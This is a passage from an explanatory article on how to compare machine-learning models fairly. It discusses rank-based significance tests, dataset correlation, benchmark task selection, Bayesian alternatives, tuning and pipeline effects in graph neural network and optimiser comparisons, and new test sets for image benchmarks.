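Here $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of at least one false alarm among all pairs, usually 0.05. The constant $q_\alpha$ grows with the number of models. At $\alpha = 0.05$, it is 1.960 for two models, 2.569 for four and 3.164 for ten. Both tests assume the datasets are independent.

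Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5, a decision tree learner, on 14 datasets. The Friedman test found a difference among them, but the Nemenyi test did not identify which versions differed, because the largest gap in average rank was 1.18 and the critical difference was 1.25. Comparing only the three tuned versions with the untuned one lowered the critical difference to 1.16, and the best tuned version then differed significantly from the untuned one. A paper that introduces one model can therefore use fewer datasets if it doesn't also test the older models against each other. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful procedures for papers that need to compare every pair.

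With four models and only three datasets, the critical difference is 2.71. The largest possible gap is 3, and gaps come in steps of a third, so the only pair that could pass is one in which one model always comes first and the other always last. (The formula is a rough guide for so few datasets.)

### Ten significant differences, then none

GraphNetz provides results of both kinds for the same four architectures: GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and a graph Transformer. Da Costa and Modenesi first trained them with ten seeds on the Planetoid splits of Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. Ten of the 18 pairwise differences between models were significant after correction for multiple tests.

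They then ranked the same architectures on ten tasks from ten areas, including predicting a property of molecules, missing links between Internet networks, and missing links between company directors. The counts in the table follow from their published scores and mean ranks.

| Model | Mean rank | Tasks on which it came first | Tasks on which it came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 2.10 | 1 | 0 |
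| GCN | 2.40 | 4 | 3 |
| Graph Transformer | 2.60 | 2 | 2 |
| GAT | 2.90 | 3 | 5 |

The Friedman test gave a p-value of 0.56. The largest gap in mean rank, 0.80 between GraphSAGE and GAT, was below the critical difference of 1.48, so none of the six pairs differed significantly.

The two results do not conflict, because the tests on the citation networks check whether new seeds would reverse the order on the same dataset and split, while the test on ten tasks checks whether the average order would hold on new tasks. The GCN beat the graph Transformer by 1.7 points on Cora and by 3.0 on PubMed, but lost to it by 1.7 on CiteSeer. All three differences were significant, so more seeds would only confirm that the order depends on the dataset.

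"Not significant" also does not mean that the four models are equal. In the Internet task, the GCN had a ROC-AUC of 0.967 and GAT had 0.652. In the task on company directors, GAT led with 0.988 and the graph Transformer came last with 0.847. These differences are large but run in opposite directions, so averaging the ranks partly cancels them. The data show only that the differences do not add up to a consistent order over ten tasks, not that the headline differences between architectures "dissolve", as da Costa and Modenesi write.

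The study also has limits that could hide a real ranking of the models. Every architecture ran with untuned default settings, and the scores come from the last pass over the training data. The two tasks that classify whole graphs use validation scores. In one of these, recognising handwritten digits, the four models got 10 to 14 per cent right, when guessing would get 10. On a network of European roads, two models had a ROC-AUC of 0.524, when guessing gives 0.5. Ranks from such tasks are close to random and tend to pull the mean ranks together. The tasks are also less varied than their subjects suggest, since seven of the ten are link prediction.

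How many tasks would have been enough? Setting the critical difference equal to a gap $g$ and solving for $N$ gives

$$
N \;=\; \frac{q_\alpha^2\,k(k+1)}{6\,g^2} \;=\; \frac{2.569^2 \times 20}{6 \times 0.80^2} \;\approx\; 34.4
$$

so a gap of 0.80 among four models would pass with 35 datasets. A gap of 1.5 would need only 10, but a gap of 0.5 would need 88.

Thirty-five datasets are probably too few for a new study. The gap of 0.80 is the largest of six, so chance has probably made it larger than the true gap. Even if the true gap were 0.80, the gap measured on 35 new datasets would fall short of the threshold almost half the time. The study would need about 60 datasets for an 80 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, if the ranks scatter as widely as they would among equivalent models.

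### Similar datasets count for less

These numbers assume independent datasets, and the standard graph datasets are far from that. Suppose A's lead over B has the same variance $\tau^2$ on each of $n$ datasets, and the average correlation between the leads on any two datasets is $r$. The formula that Bouthillier and colleagues gave for correlated runs then applies to datasets too, and the variance of the average lead is

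$$
\frac{\tau^2}{n}\,\big[\,1 + (n-1)\,r\,\big]
$$

An average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent datasets would have variance $\tau^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. The two are equal when

$$
n_{\text{eff}} \;=\; \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}
$$

With eight datasets and $r = 0.5$, the effective number of datasets, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is $8/4.5$, or about 1.8. Adding more datasets of the same kind hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which here is 2. Even a correlation of 0.02 matters in a large collection, where 115 datasets would be equivalent to about 35 independent ones.

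The value 0.5 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real benchmark. The formula assumes that the lead varies equally on all datasets and leaves out the noise of individual runs.

The right value of $r$ depends on the claim as well as the data. Suppose citation networks favour A for a shared reason, such as high homophily. If the claim is about graphs in general, this shared advantage makes the results on three citation networks correlated, so $r$ is high. If the claim is about citation networks, the shared advantage is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Only the differences between citation networks are then noise, and $r$ may be close to zero. A small benchmark of citation networks can therefore be much stronger evidence for a claim about citation networks than for one about graphs in general.

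### The choice of tasks can choose the winner

Researchers seldom draw datasets at random, and their choice can determine which model ranks first. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) recomputed the rankings on several benchmarks with some tasks left out. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, it compared about 55 models. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and six different models ranked first depending on the choice. Nearly 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed about the order of the top three.

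They also ran 32 image models on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). Its 19 tasks fall into three groups: everyday photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tasks about the structure of a scene, such as counting objects. A different model came first in each group. On the Long Range Arena, which tests Transformers on long inputs, removing a single task changed the winner in two of the four cases they report.

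These results are a good reason to distrust first places, but the rankings were more stable than you would expect from the number of different winners. Two top-three lists count as different even if they only swap two nearly tied models, and many of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one architecture. On VTAB, the ranking from the scene-structure tasks had a Kendall correlation of about 0.7 with the overall ranking, which means the two rankings put about 85 per cent of model pairs in the same order. Rankings from single tasks had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the overall ranking, or 80 per cent of pairs, though a few had negative correlations.

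The ranking also depends on how scores are averaged. On 46 Atari games, learning methods ranked differently by mean score than by median score. A few games, such as Atlantis, dominate the mean because programs can score many times higher on them than people do.

A significance test offers no protection against a convenient choice of datasets. Demšar simulated a researcher who tends to pick datasets that suit one algorithm. The simulation drew ten datasets at a time from a pool of 40, giving a dataset on which the favoured algorithm led by $d$ a weight of

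$$
\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa d}}
$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the bias. With $\kappa = 15$, a dataset on which the favourite leads by 5 points is about twice as likely to enter the sample as one on which it trails by 5. As the bias grew, the tests declared a significant difference more often. They had no way to tell a better algorithm from a better-chosen set of datasets.

The opposite approach is to choose a small set of tasks that reproduces the ranking on a large one. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) aims to do this for models that classify time series. Such a set may work only for the models whose results were used to choose it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested a method that picks tasks one by one to match past rankings. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the ranking on the chosen tasks had an average correlation of 0.99 with the ranking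 on all tasks. But when the set of agents changed, the correlation fell as low as 0.48 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Picking tasks of medium difficulty was more reliable, except on benchmarks with very few such tasks.

### Diversity against stability

Adding unlike tasks broadens a narrow benchmark, but it also makes the overall ranking depend more on how one combines the tasks. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks vote and the models are the candidates. A *cardinal* benchmark averages the scores, and an *ordinal* one combines only each task's ranking of the models.

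They measured diversity by how much the tasks disagree in their rankings, from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for none. To measure sensitivity in cardinal benchmarks, they calculated what would happen if some of a task's labels were replaced by random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task but keeps their order. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the labels on task $j$ stays intact, model $i$'s total score becomes

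$$
\sum_{j} \alpha_j\, s_{ij} \;+\; \text{constant}
$$

where $s_{ij}$ is its original score on the task and the constant is the same for every model. So adding random labels has the same effect on the ranking as giving the task less weight. Sensitivity is the largest share of model pairs that any choice of the $\alpha_j$ can reverse, as far as their search could find.

GLUE, an older set of language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and new weights could reverse 11 per cent of the pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science questions and common-sense reasoning, had a diversity of 0.82, and new weights could reverse 54 per cent. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity across the cardinal benchmarks was 0.96.

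The trade-off is partly arithmetic. If all tasks rank the models alike, no choice of weights can change the result, so a benchmark that repeats one task 100 times is perfectly stable. The figures are also worst cases, in which some tasks get almost no weight. When every task on the Open LLM Leaderboard had to keep at least half its labels, new weights could reverse the order of only 13 per cent of the model pairs.

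Ordinal benchmarks avoid the problem of unequal scales but have another weakness. Arrow's theorem, a result from the theory of voting, implies that no ordinal benchmark with at least three tasks and three models can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of task rankings.
- It ranks A above B whenever every task does.
- No single task decides the whole ranking.
- The order of A and B does not depend on which other models take part.

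Benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat the others violate the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, in which models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each. When a fourth model is added, model 2 beats it on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 moves ahead, even though the order of the original three models is unchanged on every task.

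*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses the same comparison with voting and treats developers who train on a benchmark's datasets as manipulating the votes.

### The case against mean ranks and p-values

The Nemenyi test has the same weakness, because a model's average rank depends on which other models are in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example with 20 datasets, in which algorithm A beats algorithm B by 30 points on ten and loses by 30 on the other ten. The two are tied when compared alone. When three more algorithms are added, the gap in mean rank between A and B becomes 1.5, which exceeds the test's threshold of 1.4, so the difference counts as significant.

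The same thing happens with real algorithms. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, on 54 datasets, each time alongside two of five other classifiers. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of other classifiers. An author could exploit this by entering several weakened variants of a new method, which push a rival further down the ranking on datasets where the new method wins.

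They recommend testing each pair separately with the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of the wins and losses. da Costa and Modenesi cite this advice and offer the Wilcoxon test for comparisons within a task, but they still use the Nemenyi test across tasks, where the objection applies. Their conclusion still holds, because GraphSAGE beat GAT on seven of the ten tasks, and a sign test on that pair alone gives a p-value of 0.34.

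Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, go further and argue for abandoning significance tests. A p-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if two models were equal, but researchers want to know the probability that one model is better. No two models are exactly equal, so almost any difference, however small, becomes significant with enough data. A test can also miss a large difference when there is too little data.

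Their alternative is Bayesian. It starts from a range of possible values for the true difference $\delta$ between two models and uses the results to update their probabilities. The researcher also chooses a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of differences too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues suggest one percentage point of accuracy in either direction. The analysis then gives three probabilities:

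$$
P(\delta < -0.01), \qquad P(-0.01 \le \delta \le 0.01), \qquad P(\delta > 0.01)
$$

They used both methods to compare ten pairs of classifiers on each of 54 datasets, and accepted a Bayesian conclusion only if its probability exceeded 95 per cent.

| Result of the significance test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
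| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

Only 22 per cent of the non-significant results were good evidence that two classifiers were practically equivalent. The rest were inconclusive, and a statement like "no significant difference" does not distinguish between the two cases.

Those comparisons concern one dataset at a time. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to many datasets. Its model analyses all the cross-validation results together, which also makes the estimate for each dataset more accurate than the average of that dataset's results alone.

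With the Bayesian methods, researchers can answer a better question, but they need no fewer datasets to support a general claim. The hierarchical model treats datasets as independent draws from one population, so similar datasets would make it overconfident too. The one-point region is also a choice, and in a field where new architectures often lead by less than a point, it would class many published advances as too small to matter.

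### One winner, or a model for each kind of data?

Some critics reject the search for a single best model. Dehghani and colleagues argue that the right model depends on the application, and that an average over tasks favours all-rounders over models that excel at one task. Dhar and colleagues list the same concern in their review, noting that an overall score can hide that two systems are good at different tasks.

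GAT's results in GraphNetz fit this description. It had the worst mean rank, yet it came first on three tasks. Someone who chose GraphSAGE for its mean rank and used it on the network of company directors would get a ROC-AUC of 0.902, compared with 0.988 for GAT. The mean rank is more useful to someone who has to choose one architecture and can't test any, since GraphSAGE never came last, even though it came first only once.

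Reporting which model suits which kind of data replaces one general claim with several narrower ones, and each needs its own sample of datasets. GraphNetz has only one network of directors, so it cannot show that GAT suits financial networks in general. If a researcher divided 35 datasets equally among five kinds, each kind would have seven, and the critical difference in average rank for four models would rise from 0.79 to 1.77. The narrower claims are easier to establish only if the models' order is much more consistent within a kind than across kinds.

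## Does training every model the same way make a comparison fair?

Even a ranking over dozens of unrelated datasets depends on how the networks were trained. Training each network with its own pipeline mixes the effects of architecture and training, but a shared pipeline may suit some architectures better than others.

### When the winner depends on the pipeline

Suppose two architectures get these accuracies, in per cent, under two pipelines (the numbers are invented):

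| | Pipeline 1 | Pipeline 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 82 | 83 |
| Architecture B | 80 | 86 |

Suppose one researcher trains architectures A and B with pipeline 1 and finds A ahead by 2 points, while another trains both with pipeline 2 and finds B ahead by 3. Each treated the two architectures identically, yet their rankings are opposite. If B's developers instead train B with pipeline 2 and copy A's score from an older paper that used pipeline 1, B leads by 4 points. One of those points comes from the difference in pipelines, because A would score a point higher with pipeline 2.

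To separate these effects, write the score of architecture $a$ under pipeline $r$ as

$$
s(a,r) \;=\; \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_r + \gamma_{ar}
$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_a$ is the architecture's average advantage, $\beta_r$ is the pipeline's average advantage, and $\gamma_{ar}$ is the *interaction*, which says how well this pipeline suits this architecture in particular. When A and B share a pipeline, the difference between their scores is

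$$
s(A,r) - s(B,r) \;=\; (\alpha_A - \alpha_B) + (\gamma_{Ar} - \gamma_{Br})
$$

The shared pipeline removes $\beta_r$ but not the interaction. Extra seeds and splits do not remove the interaction either, because they all use the same pipeline. In the table, the interaction moves A's lead by 5 points, from +2 to -3, while the average difference between the architectures is only half a point.

### GAT against the GCN

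Shchur and colleagues trained GAT and the GCN on the Planetoid split with one pipeline, and da Costa and Modenesi trained them on the same split with another. Each team used a single pipeline for all its models so that differences in scores would reflect the architectures. On CiteSeer, GAT beat the GCN by 1.5 points in the first study and lost to it by 4.3 in the second. The order also reversed on Cora, but the GCN won on PubMed in both studies.

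The split cannot explain the reversals, because both studies used the same one. Random initial weights are also unlikely to explain a 5.8-point swing on CiteSeer, since the standard deviation over repeated runs in the first study was below one point for both networks.

Both teams used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01 and a hidden size of 64, but they ended training differently. Shchur and colleagues stopped once the validation loss had not reached a new low for 50 passes and restored the best weights, whereas da Costa and Modenesi always ran 100 passes and scored the final network.

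The studies also differed in the penalty that keeps the network's weights small. After a search, Shchur and colleagues chose a strength of 0.001 for the GCN and 0.01 for GAT. Da Costa and Modenesi used 0.0005 for both. If the two programs define the penalty the same way, GAT's was 20 times as strong in the first study as in the second, and the GCN's was twice as strong. GAT may need the stronger penalty more than the GCN does, but this explanation is a guess because neither study changed one setting at a time.

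Two later studies tuned both networks separately for each dataset. Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, searched over settings that included the number of layers. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing to the Top*, ran a grid search, which tries every combination of the listed settings. The table shows GAT's lead over the GCN in percentage points, so a negative number means the GCN was ahead.

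| Study | Pipeline | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shchur and colleagues | One search for all datasets, early stopping | +0.9 | +1.5 | -2.0 |
| da Costa and Modenesi | Fixed settings, 100 passes | -1.8 | -4.3 | -2.7 |
| Luo and colleagues | Search on each dataset, variable depth | -0.6 | -0.9 | -0.8 |
| Lin and colleagues | Grid search on each dataset | -0.9 | -1.1 | – |

The last two studies may not have used the same test nodes as the first two, and their gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. They suggest that the two networks perform similarly on these datasets when both are well tuned, with the GCN slightly ahead if anything. The 4.3-point gap on CiteSeer probably reflects the particular settings used for GAT more than GAT itself.

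### Tuning on two datasets and testing on eight

Shchur and colleagues did more tuning than most. For each architecture, they searched over hidden sizes, learning rates, penalty strengths and rates of *dropout*, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. In all later experiments, they used the combination with the best average accuracy on Cora and CiteSeer over 100 splits and 20 initialisations. They concluded that they could attribute any remaining differences to the architectures "with high certainty".

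That conclusion is too strong, because six of their eight datasets were not used to choose the settings. Two of the six are networks of Amazon products, which are much denser than citation networks. On average, a product in Amazon Photo has about 32 links, compared with about four for a paper in Cora.

GAT did worst on the datasets that least resemble Cora and CiteSeer. On the larger version of Cora, which has 67 classes instead of seven, it trailed the GCN by 10 points. On Amazon Photo, 138 of GAT's 2,000 runs failed. Without those runs, it would have averaged between 89 and 92 per cent, against 91.2 for the GCN over all its runs.

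How much these failures should count against GAT depends on how it is used. An engineer would notice a failed run from its results on the validation nodes and start again, and restarting failed runs would have put GAT close to the GCN on Amazon Photo. But if nobody checks the runs, as in a system that retrains automatically every night, a 7 per cent failure rate is a serious fault.

When Luo and colleagues tuned on each dataset, GAT scored 94.1 per cent on Amazon Computers and 96.6 on Amazon Photo, compared with 94.0 and 96.1 for the GCN. They also trained on 60 per cent of the nodes instead of 20 per class, so better tuning may be only part of the reason GAT caught up.

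Shchur and colleagues used the same search procedure for every architecture, but the grids differed in size. They listed 980 combinations for the GCN and 6,860 for GAT, because GAT has a second dropout rate for its attention weights. A cap on the number of weights ruled out some combinations. The GCN's best learning rate, dropout rate and hidden size were each the highest value in the grid, so higher values might have worked better.

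### What retuning did for older networks

Other researchers have gone back to published comparisons and tuned the older models properly. In an early example, *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2019), Errica, Podda and colleagues compared five GNNs on nine graph-classification datasets, using more than 47,000 training runs. In each fold of a ten-fold cross-validation, they chose the settings using only the training data, then measured accuracy on the held-out data. On several chemical datasets, none of the GNNs beat a simple baseline that ignored the links. Da Costa and Modenesi cite the study as evidence that much of the field's reported progress came from how researchers evaluated their models.

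Most of the later studies concern graph Transformers, in which a node can draw on any other node instead of only its neighbours. These had seemed clearly better than older GNNs on the Long Range Graph Benchmark, whose tasks are meant to require information from distant nodes. In *Where Did the Gap Go?*, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) retuned three older GNNs and a Transformer called GraphGPS on this benchmark. On Peptides-func, where the task is to predict what a peptide does, the average precision of one of the older GNNs, the GCN, rose from 0.593 to 0.686. GraphGPS scored 0.653 and now ranked below all three older GNNs.

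Results on PascalVOC-SP, a dataset of photographs turned into graphs, show why both the older networks and GraphGPS need retuning. GatedGCN, the best of the older networks, reached an F1 score of 0.388 after tuning. That is higher than GraphGPS's original score of 0.375, but GraphGPS reached 0.444 when it was retuned too. Tuning only the older networks would have wrongly put GatedGCN ahead.

In the largest study of node classification, Luo and colleagues compared the GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE with seven graph Transformers on 18 datasets. They searched over three learning rates, three hidden sizes, four dropout rates, one to ten layers, and two kinds of normalisation or none. They also tried each setting with and without *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output. This gives 2,160 combinations for each architecture on each dataset.

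On 17 of the 18 datasets, one of the three older networks came first. The exception was Roman-Empire, a dataset of Wikipedia text that Platonov and colleagues had introduced. Some scores were much higher than those published earlier. GCN's accuracy on Roman-Empire rose from 73.7 to 91.3 per cent, and GAT's accuracy on the social network pokec rose from 72.2 to 86.2 per cent.

The GCN came first on ten datasets, GAT on four and GraphSAGE on three. The winner's lead over the best Transformer was under half a point on 11 of the 17. These results are good evidence that the Transformers' earlier lead came largely from poor tuning of the older networks, but much weaker evidence that the older networks are better.

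Luo and colleagues then removed one component at a time, which gives a real version of the invented table. These are the accuracies on Roman-Empire, in per cent:

| | Without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 74.8 | 91.3 |
| GAT | 85.2 | 90.6 |

GAT leads the GCN by more than 10 points without residual connections but trails it by 0.6 points with them. The left-hand column may exaggerate the effect of residual connections if other settings, such as depth, needed to change when the connections were removed. On Cora, however, the best GCN did not use residual connections.

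The best settings varied greatly between datasets even for a single architecture. GAT did best with one layer on Coauthor CS, a co-author network, and with 15 layers on Minesweeper. Any fixed number of layers would have kept it below its best result on at least one of the two.

The best GCN on Roman-Empire had nine layers, normalisation and residual connections, so one objection is that it is no longer the GCN that earlier papers had beaten. Luo and colleagues call these additions hyperparameters, although the arrangement of layers is usually called the architecture. They argue that the Kipf and Welling paper had already used residual connections, and that the additions are common in all kinds of neural networks. Either way, the results undermine the claim that Transformers were better because every node could draw on every other node, but they do not show that the plain two-layer GCN was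 competitive all along.

### Did the rivals get the same tuning?

A retuning study can repeat the mistake it criticises if it tunes only the models it defends. Luo and colleagues mostly avoided this. They retrained all seven Transformers with the same search space, and searched any settings specific to one model over the range given in that model's original paper. Some Transformers improved a lot. SGFormer rose from 73.8 to 82.4 per cent on pokec, though the GCN still scored higher, at 86.3. Polynormer hardly changed, which suggests its developers had already tuned it well.

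Luo and colleagues did not tune the five networks designed for heterophily in the same way, but took their scores from earlier papers. On Roman-Empire, the best of these five scored 79.9 per cent, against 91.3 for the tuned GCN. The same objection applies to this gap as to the original comparison by Platonov and colleagues, because nobody gave the specialised networks the additions that had helped the standard ones.

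In a sequel, *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2025) tested three older networks, the GCN, GIN and GatedGCN, on 14 datasets, each made up of many separate graphs. They made six common techniques available to each network, including residual connections, dropout and information about each node's position in the graph. At least one of the three networks ranked in the top three on every dataset, and on eight datasets one of them ranked first. On ZINC, a dataset of molecules, the GCN's average error fell from 0.367 to 0.076, but six Transformers still had lower errors, the lowest being 0.057.

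The search was less complete this time. The listed options allow more than 8,000 combinations, and Luo and colleagues say they did not try them all. They retrained the competing models in the same search space, found that none improved on its published score, and reported the published scores. Reporting the better of the two results favours the competing models, but readers can't see the retrained scores, which would have shown how well the search worked for networks other than the three it was meant to help.

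Some of the eight first-place leads are very small. On the molecule dataset ogbg-molhiv, GatedGCN's ROC-AUC was 0.8040 and the runner-up's was 0.8038, while both scores varied by more than 0.016 between runs. On PascalVOC-SP, the best of the older networks still trailed the leader, with an F1 score of 0.426 against 0.456.

### Borrowing a pipeline and its baselines

Once such a study has set a standard, later researchers can save work by adopting its pipeline and quoting its scores. Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (2026), in *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, did this with the 2025 study. A *sheaf neural network* learns a small matrix for each end of every link and uses these matrices to transform a neighbour's vector before mixing it in. Fiorini and colleagues replaced only the layer that passes information between nodes, so that any difference from the older networks would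 be due to the architecture.

They first ran 1,890 short experiments, with one seed each, on the same 14 datasets. These compared neural sheaf diffusion (NSD) with sheaf attention (SAN), two ways of passing information through a sheaf network. SAN also learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They ran each method with all six techniques, with each technique removed in turn, and with none. To combine results from datasets with different measures, they converted each result to a score based on its rank within its dataset, where 1 is the best.

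| | All six techniques | None of them |
|---|---|---|
| NSD | 0.564 | 0.142 |
| SAN | 0.515 | 0.346 |

The order reverses again. Fiorini and colleagues conclude that the two methods can be meaningfully compared only for a stated set of techniques. The same must apply to their comparison with older networks, because the reversal shows that holding the pipeline constant does not isolate the effect of the architecture. The choice of techniques accounted for 26.7 per cent of the variance in scores, more than all the choices about the sheaf layer together (21.1 per cent).

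The borrowed pipeline did not suit the new networks very well. Dropout had helped the older networks on most datasets, but removing it improved the sheaf networks' average score on all 14 datasets. On ogbg-ppa, a dataset of protein networks, the sheaf networks with batch normalisation fitted the training data but reached at most 11 per cent validation accuracy. The older networks had scored 81 to 83 per cent with the same normalisation. Removing batch normalisation restored the sheaf networks' accuracy, but the borrowed protocol did not allow replacing it with another kind.

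In the final experiments, with full training and five seeds, the sheaf networks did not beat the strongest published result on any dataset. Fiorini and colleagues took those results from the 2025 study, in which the pipeline was developed for the older networks. The choice of techniques could vary for the sheaf networks, but the optimiser and learning-rate schedule stayed the same. The remaining gap is therefore good evidence of how sheaf layers perform in this pipeline. It probably overstates how far sheaf networks would trail with a pipeline developed for them, though gaps averaging 30 per cent on four of the datasets are unlikely to be due to tuning alone.

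### Optimisers for language models

Research on language models often fixes the architecture and compares optimisers instead. AdamW is the usual choice, and papers on newer optimisers had claimed that these train a model to the same quality 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned ten optimisers separately on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights.

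Many earlier papers compared newer optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW. For a model with about 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied set of settings made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as much as the largest speed-up claimed for the newer optimisers. The best of them were still faster than a well-tuned AdamW, but only about 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models and 1.1 times on the largest.

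Giving every optimiser AdamW's settings would not have been fair either, because the best values for one were often poor for another. Comparing two optimisers halfway through training could also pick the wrong one, because the learning rate usually falls towards the end and their ranking could reverse during that phase.

Tuning changed the size of the advantage more than it changed which optimisers were faster. The fastest, such as Muon and Soap, all multiply the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each number separately, and they remained faster than AdamW at every model size tested. A ranking can therefore stay the same after fair tuning even when most of the claimed benefit disappears.

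### How much tuning does each model deserve?

Tuning each model separately for each dataset comes closest to what a careful user would do, but it leaves open how much tuning each model should get. Giving every model the same number of trials is simple, but a model with more hyperparameters then has more possible settings to search. Giving every model the same computing time favours fast models. On ZINC, for example, one pass over the training data took GraphGPS 21 seconds and the enhanced GCN seven, so the GCN could try three times as many settings in the same time.

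Neither rule accounts for tuning done before the study began. The usual settings for the GCN reflect years of experience on Cora, while a new architecture starts with whatever its developers tried, which favors the GCN. In a paper that introduces a new model, the bias often favors that model instead, because its developers spend much longer tuning it than the others.

Researchers can avoid choosing a single budget by reporting the score as a function of tuning effort, as Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Show Your Work*. Suppose model A scores 80 with any settings, while model B scores 84 with one setting in ten and 78 with the others. After $k$ random trials, B has missed the good settings with probability $0.9^k$, so its expected best score is

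$$
84 - 6 \times 0.9^{k}
$$

This is 78.6 after one trial, 80.1 after four and 83.3 after 20. Model A is the better choice for someone who can run up to three trials, and B for anyone who can run more. A table of scores at a fixed number of trials would not show this. Researchers who have kept the results of their trials can draw the curve without any extra training. But the curve depends on the range from which they drew the settings, since a range chosen with B in mind would make good settings easier to find.

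Lin and colleagues tuned ten models on one split of each dataset, once with a full grid search and once with a random search of 10 per cent of the grid. On Cora, CiteSeer, Actor and Wisconsin, the rank correlation between the two orders is between 0.86 and 0.96. The top model changed on three of the four datasets, but each time the two models that swapped were within 0.4 points of each other. Tuning the GCN for more than 20 times as long raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

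This seems to contradict the gain of more than 17 points that Luo and colleagues found on Roman-Empire. The results probably differ because Lin and colleagues mostly left residual connections and normalisation out of their search. A small search that includes the important choices may therefore rank models more fairly than an exhaustive one that omits them.

Running every model under a few quite different pipelines takes less compute than a full search and shows whether the models' ranking changes. The sheaf benchmark shows that this check can reveal a reversal that tuning within one pipeline would miss. If the ranking holds under every pipeline tried, the claim about the architectures is stronger, although another pipeline may still reverse it. If the ranking changes, a table with both rankings is more accurate than an average over the pipelines, which would hide the interaction between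 model and pipeline.

Fixed settings are still the right choice when researchers are not studying the training pipeline itself. *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal* compares ways of dividing a graph's nodes, and uses one configuration from earlier work for every dataset and every kind of split. Tuning would have required validation nodes chosen by one of the splitting methods being compared, so each method would have influenced the models used to evaluate it. With fixed settings, only the split varies. But the study also reports which architecture ranked first under each kind of split, and those results hold only for two-layer networks with 64 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.5.

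## Why do some rankings hold on new data?

Most of the unstable rankings so far involved small test sets, closely matched models or large changes in the data. Rankings of image classifiers have been more stable, even though their test sets seemed especially likely to give misleading results. Thousands of papers had reused the same test images, and researchers kept the ideas that scored well on them. This could have favored models that do well only on those images, a problem called *adaptive overfitting*. Dhar and colleagues list it among the recurring worries in their review.

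### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for adaptive overfitting by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most heavily used image benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. This gave 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, which they used to test models trained on the original training data.

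All the models did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their order hardly changed. The table shows a selection of the models, with each one's accuracy in per cent and its rank among all those tested.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set (rank) | New test set (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 (1) | 95.5 (1) |
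| | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9 (16) | 89.7 (14) |
| | VGG-15 | 93.0 (27) | 84.9 (27) |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 (1) | 72.2 (3) |
| | NASNet-A | 82.5 (4) | 72.2 (1) |
| | ResNet-152 | 78.3 (21) | 67.0 (21) |
| | AlexNet | 56.5 (64) | 44.0 (64) |

The top places on ImageNet did change, but only between models that were nearly tied, as with the GNNs on random splits.

To explain the lower scores, Recht and colleagues divided the change in a model's error into three parts:

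$$
L_S - L_{S'} \;=\; (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})
$$

Here $S$ is the original test set, $S'$ is the new one, and $D$ and $D'$ are the sources they were drawn from. The first bracket is the effect of adaptive overfitting, the second is the effect of a difference between the sources, and the third is the effect of chance in drawing the new images. Chance is too small to explain the drop, since 10,000 images are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point.

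Adaptive overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. The opposite happened. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was approximately

$$
\text{acc}_{\text{new}} \;=\; 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2
$$

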